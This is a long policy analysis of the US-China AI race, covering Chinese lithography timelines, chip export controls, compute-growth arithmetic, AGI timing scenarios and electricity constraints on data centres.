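China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approaches worked, such as using tin droplets to produce EUV light instead of xenon, which ASML tried first. It has also hacked ASML and hired some of its former employees. People in China's EUV project said its prototype would have been nearly impossible without those employees' knowledge. Chinese engineers can also take apart the DUV machines that China already owns. The state fund that backs China's chip industry plans to invest another $48 billion, partly in lithography, while ASML's suppliers had to justify every investment commercially.

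But ASML had excellent suppliers and customers. Zeiss was already a world leader in optics, and TSMC worked so closely with ASML that a TSMC director described them as "one team". China's suppliers have less experience, and weakness in a single component can delay the whole machine. Even for the older DUV process, Chinese companies make less than 1% of the light-sensitive coating that chip factories need. Machines also improve by being tested on real production lines, and Chinese chipmakers are reluctant to test inferior machines on theirs.

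AI might speed up China's work on EUV machines by writing control software and simulating experiments, though engineers will still need to test materials and machines. How long a ban on selling these machines to China stays effective therefore depends partly on when AGI arrives. If AGI came in 2030 and China had access to it, China could have its own EUV machines years before a forecast date of 2038. But the ban would already have affected which country developed AGI first.

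The latest news suggests a slightly earlier date for Chinese DUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* cites July 2026 reports that a state-owned company, Aishengna, had begun making immersion DUV machines. It planned about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year. The first machines are for testing at chip factories. They rely on imported Japanese parts, and nobody has published figures for their speed or accuracy.

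The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's design with a machine that ASML shipped in 2009. If these machines match that one, the second method can count the years from 2009. After that year, ASML took six years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took nine years to make 7 nm chips commercially. Adding those periods to 2026 gives 2032 to 2035, a year earlier than the previous estimate.

### Forecasts that seem to disagree

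The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion DUV machines in high volume between 2028 and 2031, but thinks it unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) relays this forecast from Bloomberg and adds that UBS puts China roughly where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before mass production of EUV machines. At ASML's pace, China would mass-produce EUV machines in 2041.

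UBS is a few years more optimistic than Low and colleagues about China's progress on DUV, and about as cautious on EUV. They differ on DUV partly because UBS forecasts when China will make many machines, while Low and colleagues forecast when factories will use them to make 7 nm chips commercially, which requires much more testing and adjustment.

Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave an earlier date in March 2026, predicting that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The EUV prediction conflicts less with the other forecasts than it seems to. ASML's own EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so China could make a few chips in 2030 and easily still be a decade from commercial production. Beijing is aiming for chips from its EUV prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was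 more realistic. The prototype had not made a working chip by late 2025, and one Chinese team's light source produces about 100 watts, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines.

In 2025, Grunewald expected China to lack EUV machines for at least another five years, and plausibly well into the 2030s. Grunewald had commented on the June forecast before publication, so this estimate is not independent support for it. Still, none of these forecasts has China making large numbers of chips with its own EUV machines before the second half of the 2030s.

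### Could China close the chip gap first?

China can get more compute without matching ASML. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 and can still buy some immersion models. SMIC uses these machines to make 7 nm chips by printing each layer in several passes (multipatterning), and has been trying to reach 5 nm the same way. A Chinese company could then use several weaker chips where an American company uses one strong chip, though this would use more electricity. The gap in compute might therefore narrow years before the gap in lithography does.

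Epoch AI puts Huawei's AI compute output in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, so Huawei would have to grow more than 25-fold relative to Nvidia to match it. Even if Huawei doubled its relative output every year while Nvidia kept growing, catching up would take almost five years, until about 2031. At that pace, Huawei would reach a quarter of Nvidia's output in a little under three years.

Multipatterning also makes rapid growth harder, because each extra pass ties up machines and creates more chances for defects. SMIC's 5 nm process apparently does not yet produce enough working chips to be viable. Grunewald expects multipatterning to reach a hard limit around 2 nm or 1.4 nm even if SMIC does it perfectly, but cost and waste would probably become the limit much sooner. Memory is another constraint, because Huawei needs fast memory for every processor it makes, and a better lithography machine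 at SMIC would not provide it. Chinese memory makers also face restrictions on machines.

Washington could make the gap harder to close. The MATCH Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other companies, and would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. It would also stop foreign engineers from servicing machines the companies already own. All of China's advanced chips are made on immersion DUV machines, so a servicing ban could reduce output sooner than a ban on new sales. Chinese factories have prepared for a servicing ban by using independent engineers and second-hand parts. A similar proposal to make allies match American restrictions was still before the Senate in November.

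Imports could close some of the gap before Chinese factories do. Smuggling and renting have given Chinese companies access to better chips than they can buy at home, so Huawei's output understates how much compute they can use. The November rule should make large-scale renting harder, but it depends on exporters knowing who their customers are. The Megaspeed case suggests that finding out can take a long time. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024.

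If AI arrives before about 2030, enforcement and licensing will determine how much compute China has. China's DUV capacity starts to matter more in the early 2030s, and if the June forecast is right, the ban on EUV machines should still limit the quality of Chinese chips until the late 2030s. The forum commenter who said controls matter most from 2025 to 2035 was roughly right, but a government cannot count on today's chip rules lasting that long.

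### Do controls speed up China's replacement of foreign technology?

Ding claims that controls speed up China's own chip industry, but Rhodium Group doubts this. Ding's claim fits the evidence since 2022 for most kinds of chipmaking machine, but not yet for lithography.

Chinese chip factories bought about 10% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2022 and 35% in 2025, according to China's semiconductor industry association. The memory maker YMTC got roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese machines. Huawei began supporting Chinese toolmakers earlier, after it lost access to TSMC's factories in September 2020, and the company that owns the lithography toolmaker Yuliangsheng grew out of that effort. Huawei probably would not have put so much into lithography if TSMC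 had still been making its chips.

But Beijing wanted its own chip equipment industry long before the controls. It founded SMEE's programme in 2002, renewed the effort in 2008 and made EUV machines a goal in 2015. It now requires companies that add factory capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers, so some of the recent growth reflects a government order. That order may be a response to the controls, so the two causes are hard to separate.

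Chinese companies switched to domestic machines fastest where the local product was nearly good enough. By 2025 domestic suppliers had more than 40% of the Chinese market for machines that etch silicon or deposit thin films on it, but only 18% for lithography, mostly in older or less demanding uses. Chinese companies still prefer ASML's lithography machines wherever they can get them. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its factory. In Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a supply-chain executive calls local lithography "still a blank spot".

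This pattern is a problem for the MATCH Act. While Chinese chipmakers can still get ASML's DUV machines, they have less reason to adopt Chinese ones, and Chinese toolmakers need that adoption to improve. Cutting off access would reduce China's chip output in the next few years but give Aishengna committed customers. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 should probably accept that tradeoff, while someone who expects it in 2045 has good reason to hesitate.

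Relaxing chip controls may not undo their effects. When Washington offered H200s, Beijing limited how many could enter the mainland, and James reports that Chinese chips already dominated the domestic market by then. The earlier bans may have convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, or it might have protected its chipmakers anyway. Either way, if the US government allows sales now, it should not expect China to abandon its own chip industry in return.

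Faster replacement also does less harm than it might seem, because without controls China would have had the foreign technology anyway. Suppose the controls bring forward China's commercial use of its own EUV machines from 2042 to 2038. Until 2038, China has worse machines than it would have had under free trade. From 2038 to 2042, it has its own machines, whereas under free trade it would have depended on ASML and the United States could have threatened to cut it off. The United States therefore loses four years of leverage, which matters only if it would have been willing to use it.

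The controls also have commercial costs. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, expects to lose $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue this financial year, and Chinese toolmakers that grow under the protection of the controls may later compete abroad. ASML has fared better. China's share of its machine sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 20% in 2026, but strong demand elsewhere led the company to raise its annual sales forecast in July.

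## What happens if computing power stops growing exponentially

Chip controls limit how much compute China has, but their effect also depends on how fast American compute is growing. If compute grows at the same steady rate in both countries, China stays a fixed number of years behind. If growth slows equally in both, China falls further behind in years, though each year brings less progress. China catches up only if its compute grows faster than America's, which is much easier once American growth slows.

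### A contest that gets more expensive

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, gives a reason to think that delay hurts China, although most people who think the next few years are decisive believe it helps China. Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. That gap would not be decisive at first, because China needs only one company with enough chips to train a leading model. GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and xAI's cluster in Memphis had about 100,000. Harithas thought China could match that cluster by pooling its chips, and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 500,000 chips or more.

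By 2030, a single leading model might need millions of chips. Harithas expects China's mix of smuggled, weakened and domestically made chips to "hit a wall" at that point. On this argument, the United States should prefer AGI to arrive in 2030 rather than 2026, because China could assemble enough chips for a 2026 model but not for a 2030 one. The argument holds only if the number of chips needed keeps multiplying. If developers stopped at clusters of 500,000 chips, China could eventually build one, and its delay would matter less and less.

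China could reach a total in the millions of chips. Its projected stock for 2025 was already that large, although many companies shared it and more than half of the chips were versions modified for the Chinese market. China falls further behind the leader only if its compute grows more slowly. Suppose the United States has five times China's compute at the end of 2026, and American compute then grows 2.5-fold a year while China's grows 1.5-fold. By the end of 2030, the ratio is almost 39 to one. But if American growth stops at the end of 2028, when the ratio is 14 to one, and China's compute keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, China catches up in mid-2035.

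China has not pooled its computing power as Harithas expected. Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the country's largest data centres, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so Horinger is about 27 months behind. The visible sites are incomplete evidence, however. Harithas warns that China might hide a large cluster at an aluminium smelter or near a hydroelectric dam, and that the United States might learn of a major advance only a year or two later.

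### How many years behind is a country with a tenth of the compute?

A short formula gives the lag. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and let the follower's compute grow g-fold a year. After t years the follower has gᵗ times as much as it has now. It reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ = R, which gives

t = ln R ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Follower's annual growth | Lag if the leader has 5 times the compute | Lag if the leader has 10 times the compute |
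|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.3-fold | 6.1 years | 8.8 years |

By the time the follower reaches the leader's current level of compute, the leader has more. Slower growth lengthens the follower's lag, but the leader also gains less in each year of it. If compute grows 1.3-fold a year, the follower is almost nine years behind, but the leader's compute grows only tenfold in that time. At sixfold annual growth, the leader would gain as much in 15 months.

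To reach parity, the follower's compute has to grow faster than the leader's. If the follower's compute doubles every year and the leader's grows 1.3-fold, the ratio between them shrinks by a factor of about 1.54 (2 ÷ 1.3) each year. A tenfold gap then closes in about 5.3 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.54). If the leader's compute were still growing 2.5-fold a year, the follower's would need to grow more than 3.8-fold a year to close the gap in the same time.

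These figures don't account for better algorithms. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need only about one-sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. If the follower can copy every improvement immediately, its effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year. With a tenfold gap in chips, its lag then falls from two and a half years to about ten months.

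The result is close to what has happened. Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That ratio of about seven to one implies a lag of almost nine months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the actual lag of Chinese models at seven months on average since 2023. The earlier calculation from compute alone put DeepSeek almost two years behind Google. Adding sixfold efficiency gains cuts the calculated gap to about ten months, at the top of Amodei's range of seven to ten. The agreement is partly luck, because countries do not use all their chips to train models and the formula leaves out distillation.

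Estimates of efficiency gains vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrow measure, the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did, and reports that it fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for developers matching a capability that already exists. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, growing 2.5-fold a year, these estimates imply a lag of between five or six months and 15 months.

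A follower that knows about an improvement may also gain less from it than the leader does. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some of the most important advances help mainly in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the compute needed at large scale by a factor of 10 to 50, while some smaller innovations save almost nothing. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute may therefore miss part of the benefit, so its lag would fall between ten months and two and a half years, and nearer the upper end if the leader kept its improvements secret.

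### Has growth slowed?

The supply of new AI chips is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

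The world's total compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than sales, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. It cannot keep outpacing sales, because the total is the sum of past sales and in the long run grows at the same rate. Growth had already slowed to 2.6-fold in the latest year. In that same year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, because newer chips run agents better than their raw speed suggests. Export controls keep most of those newer chips out of China, so counts of raw compute probably understate the American advantage in running agents.

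Leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the world total for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. But if a company started with 10% of the world's compute and grew its own fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would own all of it in just under five years.

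Money is more likely than customer demand to limit the growth of computing power. According to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, or 2% of US GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find investors to keep expanding.

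If each dollar bought 40% more compute every year, spending would have to rise about 1.8-fold a year for supply to grow 2.5-fold. After four years, spending would have grown tenfold, to about 20% of today's US GDP. Under these illustrative assumptions, growth in compute would have to slow by around 2030 unless AI made the economy much larger or chips got cheaper much faster.

Investors became more nervous in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported worries about financing and about returns on AI spending. A fall in share prices has little effect on data centres that are nearly finished, but it makes those planned for 2028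 and later harder to finance. Epoch AI's data on chip sales run only to the middle of 2026, so they would not yet show any effect on sales.

A more optimistic study, described in Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, extended the trends in training compute, power and data to 2030 and judged each possible bottleneck "likely to be surmountable". Google DeepMind commissioned the study and is spending heavily on the assumption that these bottlenecks can be overcome. The forecast also stops at 2030, roughly when the financial strain would become severe.

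### When better algorithms do most of the work

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to better algorithms rather than chips in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

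That figure counts against the idea of a wall. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, about 29,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Harithas gives almost the same number of chips for GPT-4, although those were older and weaker. In early 2025, DeepSeek alone reportedly had more than 29,000 chips of the H100's generation, though some were weaker versions. China could therefore train a model of this size several times over without pooling chips.

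Chips still matter because a leading company needs them for much more than the final training run, including testing thousands of ideas and serving its customers. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If China reaches a limit in 2030, it will probably be the cost of running a whole research programme rather than the size of one model.

Evidence from OpenAI's models supports Kaplan's view of algorithms. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-4.5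 had a lower loss than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

Reinforcement learning uses compute too. In early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic expected to be able to keep expanding it at the same pace for only one or two more years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. That suggested progress might soon slow, but then pretraining began to improve much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

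The world's supply of new chips did not speed up to match the recent acceleration in AI research. OpenAI could have given more of its own chips to pretraining, but a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, credits efficiency gains with much of the acceleration. Toby Ord suspects that the slope of OpenAI's graph changed because of how OpenAI measured loss. That is possible, since OpenAI tested the models on a small set of text from its own code, but METR's time horizons also show faster progress in 2026.

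### AGI by about 2030, or much later

According to a common argument, AGI will arrive either by about 2030 or much later. Developers can keep multiplying their compute until around 2030, but then they run short of money, chips or electricity, and progress slows. If the growth of the 2020s does not produce AGI, slower growth could take decades to do so.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide the most explicit model of such a slowdown. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress in algorithms requires ever more experiments. It follows that

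growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant and both rates are logarithmic. If the growth rate of compute halves, time horizons take twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI that completes month-long software tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is longer, at seven years, for AI that succeeds 80% of the time, because that reliability takes longer to reach and more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown.

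By the same reasoning, slower compute growth would lengthen the lag between countries. If compute growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year, its logarithmic rate would drop by about 70%. Efficiency gains that depend on compute would fall in proportion, from sixfold to about 1.7-fold a year. With a tenfold gap in chips, the follower's lag would rise from ten months to three years. People who expect algorithms to keep the follower close after compute growth slows assume that algorithms can advance without more chips.

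To illustrate the "2030 or much later" argument, suppose a forecaster adds ten percentage points to the chance of AGI for each tenfold rise in effective compute. The chance rises by about 12 points a year while effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and by about 3 points a year after the slowdown. AGI would then be much more likely to arrive in a given year before 2030 than in any one year for a long time afterwards, which makes a measure that works only from 2031 to 2035 less valuable.

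The direction of this argument is persuasive, but recent progress has been faster than its underlying model assumed. Whitfill and colleagues fitted the model to a period when time horizons doubled every seven months. METR now measures a doubling time of 3.6 months, while chip supply has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. The researchers also tested their assumption on only two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Compute predicted time horizons well within each family, though the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models.

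AI's own contribution to research may be the missing factor. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out a software-only takeoff, in which AI researchers improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for progress to keep accelerating with compute and human labour held constant, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and say it has been rising. Both numbers are rough because they come partly from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

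With the figure at 9%, a halt in chip supply today would probably slow AI progress. If the figure passes 15% before compute growth slows, the "much later" half of the argument fails, because AI could keep improving on existing chips. Some algorithms that work only at larger scales would be lost. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects that loss to be small, but asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question of its size.

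### Four causes of delay

AGI could come later than expected for several reasons, and they affect the balance of compute differently.

AGI may be harder to build than forecasters assume. If it needs a thousand times more effective compute than a forecaster assumed, 15-fold annual growth would cover the difference in about two and a half years, but after the slowdown described above it would take almost nine. While growth continues, this is the delay that suits Harithas's argument, because American companies keep buying chips that China cannot get. However, the ratio of American to Chinese compute rises only if Chinese compute grows more slowly. China may be making far more of its own chips in the early 2030s, so a long delay of this kind is less safe for the United States than a short one.

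A collapse in funding would probably hurt the United States, which leads in compute, more than China. Private companies pay for most of the American buildout, while the Chinese government could choose to subsidise its own. American companies would keep the chips they had, so their lead would not disappear immediately. But if the crash slowed American compute growth to 1.3-fold a year and China doubled its compute annually, a tenfold lead would be gone in 5.3 years. After a crash at the end of 2027, China would catch up in early 2033. China might not manage that pace, because its companies also need revenue and investors, but Nvidia would have unsold chips and more reason to press the US government to allow sales to China.

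If computing power stops growing exponentially because of a shock to chip supply, such as a war or a blockade, the effect depends on whose supply stops. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. If nobody could get new chips, the United States would keep its present compute lead of about seven to one, and China could match current American models only through better algorithms. A long stoppage at TSMC alone could be worse for the United States, which relies on it for most of its AI chips, while China makes some of its own. If American compute stood still and China's grew 1.5-fold a year, China would reach parity in just under five years.

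In a deliberate pause, AI companies would keep their chips, and their countries would keep the same share of the world's chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move compute from capability research to safety research and customers, which they could reverse later. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. But if only American companies took part, that delay would exceed the ten-month lag calculated above, and an unrestricted Chinese project could catch up with the paused models. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks, about a seventh of a ten-month lead.

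## When electricity becomes the limit

A shortage of electricity could slow the growth of computing power even if companies had enough chips and money. American developers already wait years for power in some regions, and two of the country's largest grids may run short in 2028. China has far more electricity than its AI chips can use. This advantage therefore matters most if AI transforms military and economic power in the 2030s or later, when China may have enough chips to use that electricity.

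### From chips to gigawatts

AI chips use less than half of the electricity that a data centre needs at its peak. Each server also contains ordinary processors, storage and connections, so Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 1.53 to get the power of the servers. Multiplying by another 1.14 for the network equipment between servers gives the site's IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise the total by a factor of up to 1.4. At its peak, the site therefore needs about 2.44 watts for every watt of chip power.

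Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that by June, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis had at least 440,000 recent Nvidia chips in servers drawing about 830 megawatts. The table shows the remaining calculations for this site and the same calculations for a site with a million such chips.

| | Colossus 2 (440,000 chips) | One million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 540 MW | 1.2 GW |
| Servers (× 1.53) | 830 MW | 1.9 GW |
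| All IT equipment (× 1.14) | 946 MW | 2.2 GW |
| Whole site at peak, with cooling (× 1.4) | 1,320 MW | 3.0 GW |

Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. One million chips would need about as much power as three large nuclear reactors produce.

Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with 946 megawatts of IT power. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, overtook it in October with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). By the end of November Colossus 2 was ahead again, with Epoch AI putting it at 1,246 megawatts.

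The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is 1.8 times what Colossus 2 has now. If the computing capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than fivefold by then. To make up the difference, chips would have to do about three times as much work per watt, or companies would have to start even larger sites soon.

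### How long new power takes

The quickest way to power a data centre is to bring in generators that already exist. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, switched on its first Memphis cluster four months after mobile gas generators began to arrive, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. For Colossus 2, it assembled about 1.3 gigawatts of gas turbines in nearby Southaven, Mississippi, in less than a year. A grid connection can take more than five years in Virginia or elsewhere in PJM, the largest American grid.

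Permanent gas plants take longer than mobile turbines because manufacturers have long queues. The Power Bill, an energy publication, puts the wait for turbines at about three years, not including the rest of the work. The wait could grow, as Mother Jones (2025) reported that GE Vernova, the leading American manufacturer, had a backlog of roughly a decade.

Building a transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates cited in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The United States makes too few transformers for its own needs and imports some from China, so Beijing could also slow American construction by restricting exports.

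A data centre can avoid the wait for a grid connection by running off-grid on solar power and batteries. Researchers at Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids estimated in 2024 that a large system of this kind would take around two years, including land and permits. Congress has since brought forward the end of tax credits for renewable energy, which puts developers under pressure to finish quickly. *The Great Power Up*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, suggests this change may shift more near-term generation to fossil fuels.

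Restarting a closed reactor takes about three years. In September 2024 Constellation announced that it would restart a reactor at Three Mile Island by 2028, and it later moved the date up to 2027. In October 2025 NextEra announced a restart of Duane Arnold in Iowa for early 2029. Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. New reactors take much longer. Georgia Power's parent company applied for a licence to expand its Vogtle plant in 2008, construction began in 2013, and the two new reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024.

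The table adds these lead times to a decision date of January 2027 and compares the resulting dates with AI arrival dates of mid-2028, mid-2032 and mid-2040.

| Power source | Lead time | First power | AI in 2028 | AI in 2032 | AI in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile gas turbines on site | 4 to 12 months | 2027 | Ready | Ready | Ready |
| Solar with batteries, off the grid | About 2 years | 2029 | Too late | Ready | Ready |
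| Restarted reactor | About 3 years | 2030 | Too late | Ready | Ready |
| Permanent gas plant | More than 3 years | 2030 or later | Too late | Probably ready | Ready |
| Grid connection in PJM | More than 5 years | 2032 or later | Too late | Borderline | Ready |
| Transmission line | 4 to 8 years | 2031 to 2035 | Too late | Borderline | Ready |
| New large reactor | 10 to 15 years | 2037 to 2042 | Too late | Too late | Borderline |

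These dates are for running AI. Training a new model adds 6 to 18 months, so the power needed to build the first AGI has to be available earlier.

Data centres could also get more out of the existing grid, which has spare capacity for most of the year and runs short only in the hottest or coldest hours. Duke University researchers calculated, according to Mother Jones, that cutting annual power use by 0.5% could make room for nearly 100 gigawatts of new demand. This would require no new power plants, though each site would still need wires to connect it to the grid. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 should therefore care more about flexible grid connections and turbine permits than about reactors.

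### Does energy follow chips?

In its case for why America wins, AI Futures argues that energy demand depends on the supply of chips, and that the United States can probably find enough power for 2027 and 2028. The National Center for Energy Analytics also thinks the country has the technical ability to build the gas plants and pipelines it needs in the near term, and sees institutions and regulation as the main obstacles. It expects AI to rely more on nuclear and solar power after 2030, which need infrastructure that takes far longer to build than data centres.

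Others think electricity is already the problem. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls it the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Yew and Wen report that OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" with China. Elon Musk has predicted that China will eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world, partly because of its electricity. OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI would benefit from faster approval of power plants.

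China added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. It added 543 gigawatts, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*. The United States added 53 gigawatts, its most since 2002, according to the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. American developers planned to add 86 gigawatts in 2026, but 28% of that was batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it.

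These totals exaggerate China's advantage, because much of its new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their maximum. Actual generation is a better comparison. Yew and Wen report that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States.

China's expansion is also slowing. Its generating capacity reached 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October 2026, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to official figures in Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). That implies an increase of about 410 gigawatts. The average plant ran for 2,406 hours between January and October, 214 fewer than in the same months of 2025, and large producers' output rose only 1.8%. China's generating capacity is growing faster than its demand for electricity, so it has room for new data centres.

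China's official plans would allow it to slow its expansion further. It aims to add 1,500 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030, or 300 a year. Carbon Brief's *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ for renewables mean for climate change?* calculates that China can meet its wind and solar target by adding only about 160 gigawatts a year, around half of the solar capacity it installed in 2025. But China reached its previous target six years early, so the plan is probably a minimum.

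American grids have much less power to spare. PJM's auction for supply in 2028 and 2029 fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, EconoTimes reports. The shortfall is enough to run about five sites as large as Colossus 2 was in June. The main Texas grid's operator forecasts too little power to meet demand in the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

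EIA data in Electrek's *Renewables’ installed capacity to beat natural gas within a year* suggest that about 83 gigawatts of new renewables and batteries will be added by June 2027, while fossil and nuclear capacity will fall by about 3 gigawatts. The new solar panels and batteries will help much more on hot summer days than on long winter nights.

Even so, an American electricity shortage in 2028 would not put China ahead, because China lacks the chips to use its electricity. Huawei's output depends heavily on fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it will get from domestic suppliers in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. AI Futures is probably right about which country would lead in 2028, but its confidence that the United States can avoid bottlenecks seems less justified.

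AI Futures concedes that longer AI timelines would favour China. If Chinese factories were making very large numbers of chips by 2035, China could connect them to power quickly, while American companies might still be waiting for transmission lines that nobody had started building by 2030.

### What the demand forecasts assume

The most detailed recent official forecast comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Energy. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They project 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.)

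These electricity projections combine industry forecasts of how many servers and chips companies will buy with estimates of how much electricity each will use. The chip forecasts are uncertain. Recent ones cut the number of AI chips expected to ship in 2030 by as much as half but raised expected revenue, because companies are buying fewer, more powerful chips. The projections also depend heavily on how hard companies run their chips. Buying 15% fewer chips would lower projected electricity use in 2030 by about 11%, while heavier use of the chips that run finished models would raise it by about 21%.

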